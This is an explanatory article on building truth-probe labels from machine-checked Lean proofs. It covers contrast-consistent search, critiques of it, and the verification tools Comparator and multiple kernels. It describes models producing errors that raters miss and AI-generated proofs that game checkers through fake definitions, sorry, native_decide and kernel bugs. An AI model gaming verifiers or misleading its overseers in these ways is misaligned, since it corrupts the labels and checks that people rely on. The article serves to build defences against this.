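# Proof-checked mathematical statements as labels for truth probes

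## What is a truth probe, and why would it need mathematical proofs?

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal state to predict whether a statement is true. Researchers build them because a model's text does not reliably reflect the information stored in the model. A model trained to imitate human writing can repeat common misconceptions, and a model trained to earn high ratings can produce errors that the raters miss. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) describes both problems and proposes using the model's internal state instead of its output. If that state differs between true and false statements, a probe can detect the difference even when the text is wrong.

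Their method is appealing because it needs no labelled examples, but a search without labels can return several candidate probes, such as one that tracks what is true and another that tracks what people believe. Choosing between them requires at least a few trusted true/false labels that don't depend on human opinion or the model's own answers. Mathematics can supply some, because a computer program can check a proof line by line.

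### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, a list of often thousands of numbers. These vectors are the model's activations. To probe a statement, a researcher runs it through the model and copies the vector, h, at a chosen layer and position, often the last token.

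A linear probe turns h into a single number:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries, and b is a constant. The sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. With w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and h = (1, 0.5), the score is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, and the probability is about 0.73. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Researchers keep the probe this simple because a weighted sum has little capacity to compute whether a statement is true. If it separates true statements from false ones, the model must already have computed something closely related.

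To train a supervised probe, a researcher collects statements with known truth values and fits w and b so that the probe reproduces those values, usually by logistic regression. The probe learns whatever best predicts the labels, so if the labeler made systematic mistakes, a direction that tracks the labeler's judgments will fit better than one that tracks the truth. An unsupervised probe is fitted to activations alone, using some property of truth in place of labels.

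### Contrast-consistent search

Burns and colleagues chose logical consistency as that property. A statement and its negation have opposite truth values, and the researchers argued that few other features inside a model behave this way. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's activations that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation.

The method starts with a contrast pair, which is two texts made by adding opposite answers to the same question. For example, adding "Yes" to "Is n² + n even for every natural number n?" gives x⁺, and adding "No" gives x⁻. One of the two is correct, but the method doesn't need a label showing which. A few hundred such questions make a training set.

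The next step is normalisation. The activations for x⁺ and x⁻ differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. The difference in wording is large and irrelevant to truth. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, then does the same for the "No" texts. Both groups now have the same mean, so the last word alone no longer separates them.

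The probe then assigns a probability of being true to each text, p⁺ and p⁻, and training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss with two terms:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything meets this condition, but the confidence term gives it a penalty of 0.25. The confidence term isn't enough on its own either, because it is zero for a probe that outputs 0 for everything. If a probe gives p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. The training loss is the average of this sum over all the pairs. To classify a question after training, the researcher checks whether the mean of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ exceeds 0.5.

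Training sorts answers into two groups without determining the sign, meaning which group is the true one. The loss is zero whether a probe outputs (1, 0) or (0, 1) on a pair, so a probe that marks every true answer with a 1 fits no better than one that marks every false answer with a 1. For their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used labels to choose the assignment with the higher accuracy, though they also sketched a label-free alternative that uses conjunctions of statements.

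The results were good enough to start a line of research. Burns and colleagues tested the method on six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, reading comprehension and common-sense questions. Averaged over all but one model, whose training had included most of those datasets, the probes were 71.2% accurate. Taking the model's own preferred answer, after rebalancing so that both answers came up equally often, gave 67.2%. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so the unsupervised probe closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two. A second test bears more directly on the method's purpose. The researchers put wrongly answered questions before the prompt to draw the model into answering wrongly too. For UnifiedQA, one of the models, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is evidence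 that the probe picks up something other than the model's next output, but it comes from a single model. Most of the others gave equally accurate answers with or without the misleading prefix.

### Burns's argument that the candidates are few

High accuracy doesn't show that the direction found represents truth, because on film reviews and simple factual questions, what is true and what a person would say is true are almost always the same. Collin Burns, the paper's first author, acknowledged this in 2022 and thought that the models of the time might represent only something like what a person would say. Burns was concerned about future models that hold information no human has.

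Representing whether a statement is true helps a model predict text, because a passage that has been accurate so far will probably stay accurate. Representing whether a human would think the statement is true also helps, since humans wrote the text. Representing whether Bill Gates would think it is true helps little unless the prompt raises the question. So a model should consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features. A researcher can list them by running a search such as contrast-consistent search, recording the direction it finds, and searching again for another direction that also satisfies the consistency conditions but is uncorrelated with the first. If one of these directions represents truth, the researcher only has to pick it from a short list instead of finding it in a space with thousands of dimensions.

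Burns measured the number of remaining candidates in bits, where k bits distinguish 2^k candidates. Burns guessed that one to three bits would remain, or two to eight candidates, and that even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not make much difference. Burns hoped to supply these last bits without labels. Trusted labels could also supply them, and less information is needed from the labels when there are fewer candidates.

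The argument could fail in two ways. First, a model could hold the relevant information without ever computing whether the sentence in front of it is true, in which case no probe of this kind would find a truth value. Burns raised this worry and compared it with MuZero, a system that plays games at a superhuman level but whose knowledge of them has no connection to language. Second, a model might have many features that behave like truth. Burns offered the idea that there are only a few as a hypothesis, and experiments published a year later bear on it.

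### Consistency does not choose

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that many properties besides truth satisfy the consistency conditions. Take any yes/no property of questions, however irrelevant, such as whether the question contains the word "prime". Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. A probe with p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q) is optimal even though it only detects that property, because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, which makes both terms of the loss zero.

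Their second theorem extends the point to probes with intermediate probabilities. Given any probe and any list of verdicts, we can replace p⁺ by 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ by 1 − p⁻ on each question where they disagree. The new probe reproduces the list, and its total loss is the same as the original probe's under a version of the loss that treats p and 1 − p symmetrically.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems show only that such probes exist as mathematical functions. The theorems leave open whether a linear probe on real activations can express these functions, or whether training would find them. That depends on which features are prominent in the activations. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a later paper on the same method, points out that the method tacitly assumes that once normalisation has removed the most prominent difference, the yes/no wording,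 the next most prominent one is knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether unsupervised probes would learn a feature unrelated to truth. In one experiment, they asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added a random word to each prompt, "Banana" to half and "Shed" to the rest. They ran the prompts through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points. Accuracy on the reviews' actual sentiment dropped to 50%, which is chance. Two simpler unsupervised methods, which look for the main axis of variation or for two clusters, learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed". With contrast-consistent search, many of the 50 runs did so with 100% accuracy, though the runs differed only in their initial weights.

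The next experiment used a more realistic distraction than stray bananas. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, and then stated, at random, that Alice thought the review positive or negative. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. With a model tuned to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view emphatically. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice's general attitude towards companies and left the model to infer her verdict in each case. Almost half of the contrast-consistent probes then followed Alice's view on the texts about companies and did fairly well on the other texts.

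That last result is the most worrying for anyone relying on an unsupervised probe, since such a probe would pass most checks. It is less at odds with Burns's picture than it may seem, because Burns had expected a named person's opinion to become a feature when the prompt brings it up, and all three experiments worked by planting something in the prompt. The experiments show that a low loss cannot identify the right feature, but not how many truth-like features a model has when nobody plants one. Farquhar and colleagues also cited a finding that the main-axis method, which has no consistency term, performs 97–98% as well as contrast-consistent search, so the consistency loss seems to have contributed little.

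### Where human labels give out

We can collect some labels and check which candidate agrees with them. This rules out "Banana" and "Shed", because anyone can judge a film review, but it doesn't rule out "what people believe".

Human labels can't show whether a probe tracks what is true or what people believe. When people are right about a statement, both candidates give the same answer, so the label can't separate them. Only statements that people get wrong can separate them, but a person labeling such a statement repeats the mistake, so the label counts as evidence for "what people believe" and against "true". When a statement is too hard for people to judge, the label is a guess. Collecting more human labels doesn't solve these problems.

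Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, measured the shortfall on a task where models do better than people. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the task is to tell which the man wrote. Five annotators got 60% right on the test examples and 53.8% on the examples meant for prompting the model. A model given correct labels reached 80%, and so did a model using the researchers' method, which searches for a set of labels that are mutually predictable and free of contradictions. A model given the annotators' labels did worse. The annotators never contradicted themselves, which shows that consistent labels can still be wrong.

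The researchers could score all this only because the bloggers had stated their own gender, which gave a record that didn't depend on annotators' judgement. They also built a task on which their label-free method was bound to fail, ranking poems by an arbitrary preference for those that mention the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in how the model represents a good poem corresponds to that preference. A method without labels finds what is already prominent, and only correct answers from outside can show whether that is what one wanted. Such answers are scarce for questions beyond human judgement, since there is usually no record to look up. Mathematics is an exception, because a machine can check a proof, and checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

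### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, which is as strict as a programming language. A person or an AI system writes the claim and its proof in that language, and a small part of the program, called the kernel, accepts or rejects the proof. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is the most widely used among mathematicians. Rocq, formerly called Coq, and Isabelle do the same job. In *From Trust to Verification* (2026), the Simons Foundation describes the problem they address as a "trust bottleneck": no mathematician can personally verify every result that new work depends on, so mathematicians rely on authors and journals they know. A formal proof removes much of that dependence because the kernel checks it the same way whoever wrote it. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich remarks there that Lean will certify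 17 + 18 = 35 whether or not the result is interesting. An uninteresting truth is fine for labelling, provided the candidates disagree about it.

Proof checking can give a statement a trusted label before mathematicians understand why it is true, as recently happened with the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean written with an AI model. That day, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) listed it as the least "digested" of three new results because it was available only as Lean code, and he expected that working out its strategy would take some time. Checking it took about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, logged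 that all 175,187 modules compiled, that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof, and that it relied on no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. The Lean community certified the result the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026).

People were still involved. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and the community used two separate tools to confirm that the proved theorem matched that statement. But nobody had to judge whether the hypothesis was true, and such judgments are what contaminate human labels.

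### Three statements

Three statements will serve as examples throughout.

The statement "n² + n is even for every natural number n" is true because n² + n = n(n + 1), the product of two consecutive numbers, one of which is even.

The statement "n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n" is false, but the formula gives a prime for every n from 0 to 39. At n = 40 it gives 1600 + 40 + 41 = 1681, which is 41². A feature that tracked "what someone would conclude after trying twenty cases" would classify the statement as true, so the statement can distinguish such a feature from one that tracks truth.

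Goldbach's conjecture, which grew out of a letter that Christian Goldbach wrote to Leonhard Euler in 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 20 = 3 + 17. Computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but as of early December 2026 nobody has proved or disproved it. *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra proved a weaker version in September, with a proof checked in Lean. In that version, each of the two summands needs only to have an odd number of prime factors, counted with repetition. This allows non-primes such as 8 = 2 × 2 × 2, so the theorem does not imply the original conjecture. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint posted on 4 December, still treats Goldbach's statement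 as a conjecture. A truth probe will still output a probability that the statement is true, but for now there is no proof or disproof to check that probability against.

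## How does a checked proof become a true or false label?

To label a sentence such as "n² + n is even for every natural number n", a researcher first writes a formal version of it, P, in the language of a proof assistant. People or an AI system then search for a proof of P and a proof of its negation, ¬P ("not P"). The label is "true" if the proof assistant's kernel accepts a proof of P and "false" if it accepts a proof of ¬P. If the search finds neither before time or money runs out, the statement gets no label. If the kernel accepted proofs of both, the axioms would be inconsistent or the kernel would have a bug, and the researcher would have to discard the whole batch of labels.

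### Two labels in Lean

Here is a complete Lean file that earns the first running example the label "true":

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem always_even : ∀ n : ℕ, Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  intro n
  have h : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact Nat.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's community-maintained mathematics library, which contains the definition of `Even` and many proved facts. The next line names the theorem and states that n² + n is even for every n in ℕ, the natural numbers. Everything after `:= by` is the proof, written as a series of commands, called tactics, that build it piece by piece. `intro n` takes an arbitrary n. The `have` line proves that n² + n = n(n + 1) using `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities. `rw [h]` uses this identity to rewrite the goal as "n(n + 1) is even". The last line finishes the proof with the Mathlib fact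 that a number times its successor is even.

The second example, that n² + n + 41 is always prime, gets the label "false" from a proof of its negation:

```lean
theorem not_always_prime : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := by
  intro h
  have h40 : Nat.Prime (40 ^ 2 + 40 + 41) := h 40
  norm_num at h40
```

In Lean, ¬P is shorthand for "P implies a contradiction". So `intro h` assumes that the formula always gives a prime and names this assumption h. The next line applies h to n = 40. `norm_num`, an arithmetic tactic, computes the value as 1681 and shows that it is not prime, which contradicts h.

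Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking that the object has the right type. Tactics only build the proof, and Lean's kernel then checks it from scratch, so a bug in a tactic would not make either label wrong.

For Goldbach's conjecture a researcher can write the statement but not the proof:

```lean
theorem goldbach : ∀ n : ℕ, 2 < n → Even n →
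    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  sorry
```

Lean compiles a statement of Goldbach's conjecture with `sorry` in place of a proof, but gives a warning. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* that compiling a statement this way shows only that it is well formed, so Goldbach's conjecture gets no label.

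### `sorry` and the three axioms

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder that closes any goal by invoking an axiom called `sorryAx`. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, warns that `sorryAx` can prove anything, so a proof that depends on it certifies nothing. The dependence can be hard to see because Lean's editor puts blue check marks next to a theorem whose own proof is complete, even if that proof uses an earlier lemma that ends in `sorry`.

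The command `#print axioms always_even` settles the matter by listing every axiom the theorem rests on, directly or through other theorems. An ordinary finished proof shows at most three:

- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when we group objects by some relation, related objects become equal in the new type. This is how 1/2 and 2/4 can be the same fraction.
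- `Classical.choice`: from the fact that a type has at least one element, we can obtain an element.

Together they give the usual logic of mathematics, including the law of excluded middle, "P or not P".

A fourth name on a proof's list of axioms calls for an explanation. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that earned Lean's blue check marks. The firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains the trick. For a slice of a text starting at an astronomically large position, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, while its compiled code gave the whole text. The proof combined these contradictory results, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. But it had to use `native_decide`, a tactic that trusts the compiler as well as the kernel, and this added an extra axiom to the list. Labeling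 the theorem true because of this proof would have been right only by luck, since the same trick would also have "proved" the theorem's negation.

Kernels can also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem, that passed both Lean's kernel and a slightly outdated independent one. A fix was ready an hour after the bug report, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). The usual precaution is to check a proof with several kernels written by different people, and since October a single command has done this for Lean with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own consistency and checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). Rechecking thousands of labels therefore takes very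 little compute. In December, con-leche's creator, Joachim Breitner, wrote in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being instructed to.

### A proof of the agreed statement

A clean axiom list does not show that the theorem is the one the researcher asked about. Suppose an AI system returns a file with the theorem `∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)`, and the kernel accepts it. The file might not import Mathlib and might instead define `Nat.Prime` so that every number counts as prime. The theorem would look just like the agreed one, and a careless researcher would label a false statement "true".

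The reference manual for Lean tells users to treat unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, and it recommends a tool called Comparator as the gold standard for them. The researcher puts the agreed statement, with `sorry` for a proof, in a file called `Challenge.lean`. The prover's work goes in `Solution.lean`. Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, describes what happens next:

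1. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, since Lean code can run arbitrary commands while it compiles, and exports the result.
2. It compares the two statements along with every definition they depend on. The home-made `Nat.Prime` fails here.
3. It checks the proof's axioms against a permitted list, normally the standard three, which catches `sorry` and `native_decide`.
4. It replays the whole solution through the kernel, so nothing depends on what the prover's own copy of Lean accepted.

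To label a statement P, the researcher needs one challenge for P and another for ¬P. P is labeled true if a submission passes the first challenge and false if a submission passes the second.

Different checkers can give slightly different results. In *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), AI models tried to prove or disprove 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. SafeVerify, an older tool with the same purpose as Comparator, accepted 147 of Claude Opus 4.8's results. Comparator rejected five of these, whose formal statements had an unusual defect, and accepted two others on which SafeVerify had run out of resources, for a total of 144.

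Many published proofs haven't been through these tests. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on interpreting such claims, cautions that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on these papers. A researcher who wants labels from the collection would have to run the tests first.

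### Two ways to pose the question

The simplest way to pose the question is to set two goals, P and ¬P, and give credit for proving either. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) did this with 68 conjectures based on open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. In the main run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra proved one conjecture and disproved another. Further attempts with bigger budgets brought the total to three proofs and two disproofs.

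A labeler who relied on expert opinion would probably have marked one of the disproved statements "true". Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however strictly one defines "very nearly", some infinite graphs that are very nearly two-colourable still need infinitely many colours. The checked proof shows that under a strict enough definition three colours always suffice, so the correct label is "false".

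A researcher can often split a question that has no yes/no answer into statements that are each true or false. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom turned it into three conjectures, one for each number. A proof of any one would disprove the other two.

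Algebra provides many more yes/no questions. The Equational Theories Project, which Terence Tao started, asks whether one algebraic law implies another. For example, if x = x∗y for all x and y, then x = x∗x, because y can be x. *Checks for correctness* (Rute, 2025) counts 10,657 true and 586,925 false implications that the project settled explicitly in Lean. A contest on Reservoir, Lean's package index, uses the same material and requires a certificate with every answer, either a proof for "true" or a finite structure in which the first law holds and the second fails for "false".

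The other way to pose the question is as a single goal, with a blank for the truth value:

```lean
def answer : Prop := sorry

theorem question :
    answer ↔ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41) := sorry
```

The prover replaces the first `sorry` with `True` or `False` and the second with a proof. "True ↔ P" is provable exactly when P is, and "False ↔ P" exactly when ¬P is, so the value that replaces the first `sorry` is the label. The format also works for questions such as "what is the smallest n with this property?", where a number replaces the first `sorry`.

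The weakness is that the prover can fill the blank with the question itself. If `answer` is defined as `∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)`, both sides of the ↔ are identical and the proof is trivial. Comparator would accept this proof. Its documentation gives the same example with the Riemann hypothesis and advises an additional check, perhaps by a human. For yes/no questions, a simple remedy is to accept only the literal words `True` and `False` in the blank. Other kinds of answer require judgement. For example, Lin and colleagues note that a prover asked to find all real x with x² = 4 can answer "the set of x with x² = 4".

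The position of the variable can cause a subtler problem. Suppose the researcher writes `theorem question (n : ℕ) : answer ↔ Nat.Prime (n ^ 2 + n + 41)` to ask whether every n gives a prime. Because n is outside the ↔, the same truth value must work for every n. `True` fails at n = 40, where the number is composite, and `False` fails at n = 0, where it is 41, a prime. The answer to the question is no, but the goal can't be proved with either value. If the statement and its negation are separate goals, a hasty researcher might make a similar mistake by writing the negation as "no n gives a prime" instead of "not every n gives a prime".

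*Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau, Mercuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open conjectures, that originally used the fill-in form for yes/no questions. The collection now states P directly and lets the solver prove P or ¬P, partly to make it easier to use tools like Comparator and partly because of mistakes in where variables were placed. This form is better for producing labels because the prover writes only a proof.

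### Lean, Rocq and Isabelle

The procedure is the same in all three proof assistants, and each has its own version of `sorry` and its own command to reveal it. They differ in their logic, what they keep of a proof, and their libraries.

| | Marker for a missing proof | Command that reveals it | "P or not P" | Keeps the proof for other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean with Mathlib | `sorry` | `#print axioms` | follows from the standard axioms | yes |
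| Rocq | `Admitted` | `Print Assumptions` | only if the user adds an axiom | yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | `sorry` | `thm_oracles` | built into the logic | not by default |

The proof checker's logic matters most for the labels. Lean can prove "Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is not" in one line, without showing which. Rocq without extra axioms follows constructive logic, in which a proof of "A or B" has to contain a proof of A or a proof of B, so it cannot prove "P or not P" for every P.

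Some statements have neither a proof nor a disproof in plain Rocq, although ordinary mathematics settles them immediately. One example is the claim that every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s either contains a 1 or consists entirely of 0s. A proof in plain Rocq would yield a method for deciding whether any given program ever outputs a 1, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no such method exists. A disproof is also impossible, because Rocq remains consistent when a user adds the law of excluded middle, which implies the claim. A pipeline using plain Rocq could therefore never label this statement, while one using Lean could label it "true" with a proof of a line or two.

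This problem does not affect the running examples, because both proofs above have constructive versions. One is a short induction and the other is a calculation at n = 40. The problem arises with claims about arbitrary infinite objects, which are common in analysis. A researcher using Rocq can avoid it by permitting the classical axiom. The list of permitted axioms should be fixed before the search begins, because some schools of constructive mathematics adopt axioms that make the claim about sequences false.

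Isabelle/HOL is classical from the start, so it does not have this gap. Its kernel has a special data type for theorems, and only the kernel's own rules of inference can create anything of that type. Because those rules must have produced any theorem in the system, Isabelle does not need to store the derivation. Lean and Rocq instead store a proof object, which a second kernel can check without running any of the prover's code. This is convenient for researchers who publish labels for others to verify.

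Lawrence Paulson, Isabelle's creator, doubts that the convenience justifies the memory it uses. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and notes that both accepted the Collatz "disproof". De Moura draws the opposite lesson from that case, because it took two unrelated bugs for the disproof to pass both, and one of them had been fixed a week earlier. De Moura's argument is stronger for labelling, since a false label then requires two failures instead of one, and the extra check is done by machine.

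Libraries determine which statements a researcher can write down. Lean's library, Mathlib, has over a million lines. Firsching and colleagues call it the largest formal mathematics library and chose Lean because of it, but they still had to write 251 files of supporting definitions and lemmas that Mathlib lacks. Isabelle's users have built a large collection called the Archive of Formal Proofs. *Large-Scale Formal Proof for the Working Mathematician* (2023), a report on the ALEXANDRIA project, lists formalised results by the Fields medalists Roth and Gowers and says the team never had to abandon a development halfway. Rocq's best-known library, Mathematical Components, grew out of formal proofs of the four-colour theorem and the odd-order theorem in group theory. Lean, Isabelle or Rocq would do for a few hundred labels in elementary number theory. For open conjectures, Lean is the practical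 choice because the vetted statements are in Lean.

### What the label is attached to

The label "true" could apply to the formal text (the line of Lean), to the informal text (the English sentence), or to the mathematical fact that both are meant to express. A kernel check supports the label only for the formal text, because it establishes only that this exact statement follows from the definitions it uses and the permitted axioms. The Lean manual likewise distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

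We can infer that a formally proved statement is true only if the axioms do not prove falsehoods. The consistency proof for con-leche supports this by showing that whatever this kernel accepts has a model in set theory, assuming that set theory is consistent. Someone who accepts ordinary mathematics has little reason to doubt that assumption.

The step from the formal statement to the informal one is much less secure. Problem 741 on the Erdős list involves the "density" of a set of whole numbers, roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. That share may not settle on a fixed value, so mathematicians use several definitions. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an earlier AI system disproved part of the problem for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version with lower density is still open. The correct label for the same English sentence could therefore be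 "false", "true" or none, depending on which formal version is used.

A proof-checking kernel cannot determine whether a formal statement matches the English, so people have to read it. Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the Erdős problems, personally reviewed the benchmark's 18 automatically translated statements. Contributors to Palomar, a registry of formal proofs, are asked to keep the statement in a short, separate file so that readers can audit it without reading the proof.

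A truth probe needs a label for the text given to the model. If a researcher gives the model Lean code, the kernel's verdict applies directly. But people seldom express beliefs in Lean, so the candidate "what people believe" may behave differently there than on prose, where the probe will be used. If the researcher gives the model the English sentence, the label's reliability depends on how accurately the English and Lean versions match.

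The researcher also has to keep track of negations, because the theorem `not_always_prime` is true and the "false" label belongs to the claim it refutes. One proof therefore labels two sentences, "n² + n + 41 is always prime" as false and "n² + n + 41 is not always prime" as true. These form a contrast pair of the kind that contrast-consistent search uses.

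## Why is a statement harder to label false than true, or the other way round?

A prover can fail to prove a statement because the statement is false, or because the proof is too long for the time and money available. The failure looks the same either way, so the label "false" needs a checked proof of the negation. A researcher who marked every unproved statement false would mark both Goldbach's conjecture and its negation false, since nobody has proved either.

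Careful systems therefore allow a third verdict, "inconclusive". *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translations of mathematical reasoning into Lean, gives each statement and its negation to a small prover and records "proved", "refuted" or "inconclusive". The prover gets only two attempts, so "inconclusive" means little. *Maestro* (2026) describes a team of proof-writing agents in which one agent only judges claimed refutations. It accepts either a compiled proof of the exact negation, covering every variable and premise of the original, or a compiled countermodel, a concrete structure where the premises hold and the conclusion fails. Otherwise it rejects the proposed counterexample or marks the result inconclusive.

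A model's argument in ordinary prose can't replace a checked proof. MathArena, a platform that tests models on mathematics, has 87 items on whether models reject false research claims. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.5, reports that models frequently claim to prove false statements.

### One number or infinitely many

Whether a statement is easier to label true or false depends largely on its logical form. The claim "n² + n + 41 is composite for some natural number n" can be proved with one example, n = 40, which gives 41². The same example refutes the claim that the formula always gives a prime. But checking examples can't prove that n² + n is even for every n, because infinitely many values would remain unchecked. The proof needs an argument that covers every n at once, in this case that n² + n = n(n + 1) and one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

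| Form of the claim | Example | To get "true" | To get "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some n has a checkable property | n² + n + 41 is composite for some n | one number | a general argument |
| Every n has a checkable property | n² + n is even for every n | a general argument | one number |
| Infinitely many n have a checkable property | n² + n + 41 is prime for infinitely many n | a general argument | a general argument |

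A property of numbers is checkable if a computer program, given any number, always stops and outputs yes or no. Logicians call a claim that some number has a checkable property Σ₁ ("sigma-one"). By a theorem called Σ₁-completeness, every true Σ₁ claim has a proof, even in systems of arithmetic far weaker than Lean's logic. If the claim is true, a search through 0, 1, 2 and so on will eventually reach a number with the property. The program's run on that number is finite, so writing it out step by step gives a proof. The negation of a false "every n" claim is a true Σ₁ claim, so a false "every n" claim always has a disproof.

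The opposite labels have no such guarantee. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a consistent system of axioms covers basic arithmetic, and a program can recognise its axioms, then some true "every n" claim has no proof in that system.

Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has the "every n" form. It also contains a "there exist", for the two primes, but both are smaller than the even number, so a computer can try them all. If the conjecture is false, some even number above 4 × 10¹⁸ is a counterexample, and a computer given that number could in principle confirm it. If the conjecture is true, it may or may not have a proof.

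Checking individual cases can't settle whether infinitely many numbers have some property, so such claims can be hard to label either true or false. Finding a million values of n for which n² + n + 41 is prime doesn't prove that there are infinitely many, and a long stretch without any doesn't show that they have run out. The claim that a sequence is bounded above is similar, since any proposed bound has to hold for infinitely many terms. In Adamczewski's OEIS Open experiments on integer sequences, an AI model refuted one such claim by showing that the sequence reaches at least 10^(k−1) at step 10^k − 1 for every k.

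Another conjecture in that collection shows what refuting a "there exists" claim requires. The conjecture was that 150 numbers whose prime factors all end in the same digit, such as 39 = 3 × 13, form an evenly spaced sequence with a gap of at most 2025. Confirming it would have required only a starting point and a gap. Refuting it meant ruling out every possible starting point for every allowed gap, which the model did with a divisibility argument. If two primes with different last digits have a product of at most 150 and neither divides the gap, then one of the 150 terms is divisible by both, which breaks the rule. Applying this to enough pairs shows that the gap must be a multiple of 2310 or 2730, both of which exceed 2025.

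Benchmarks that accept only a concrete object as an answer, such as a graph with some required property, can't reward a proof that no such object exists. Adamczewski and Bloom note that such a task has no solution if the object doesn't exist. FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark of this type, estimates that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable. Letting the solver prove the negation removes this difficulty.

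Even when a counterexample must exist, checking small cases may not find it. In 2013 Zhi-Wei Sun conjectured a limit on how many terms of the sequence 2^k − k are needed to produce every possible remainder on division by n. A model refuted this at n = 550,172, where the sequence needs at least 17,135,927 terms and the conjecture allows at most 17,135,925. The attempt cost $56. Someone who tested only the first few thousand values of n could easily have believed the conjecture.

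Proving that a counterexample works can also require a general argument. A Sierpiński number is an odd number k for which k × 2^m + 1 is composite for every m ≥ 1. Another conjecture in the collection was that certain pairs of Sierpiński numbers, 28 apart, never have a third between them. The model found a pair that does, but it still had to prove that the number in between is Sierpiński, which meant ruling out primes for infinitely many values of m. It did this by finding eight primes such that, for every m, at least one of them divides k × 2^m + 1. This is normal outside number theory. The function |x| refutes the claim that every continuous function is differentiable, but a formal disproof has to prove that |x| is continuous and that it has no derivative at 0.

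### Looking for counterexamples

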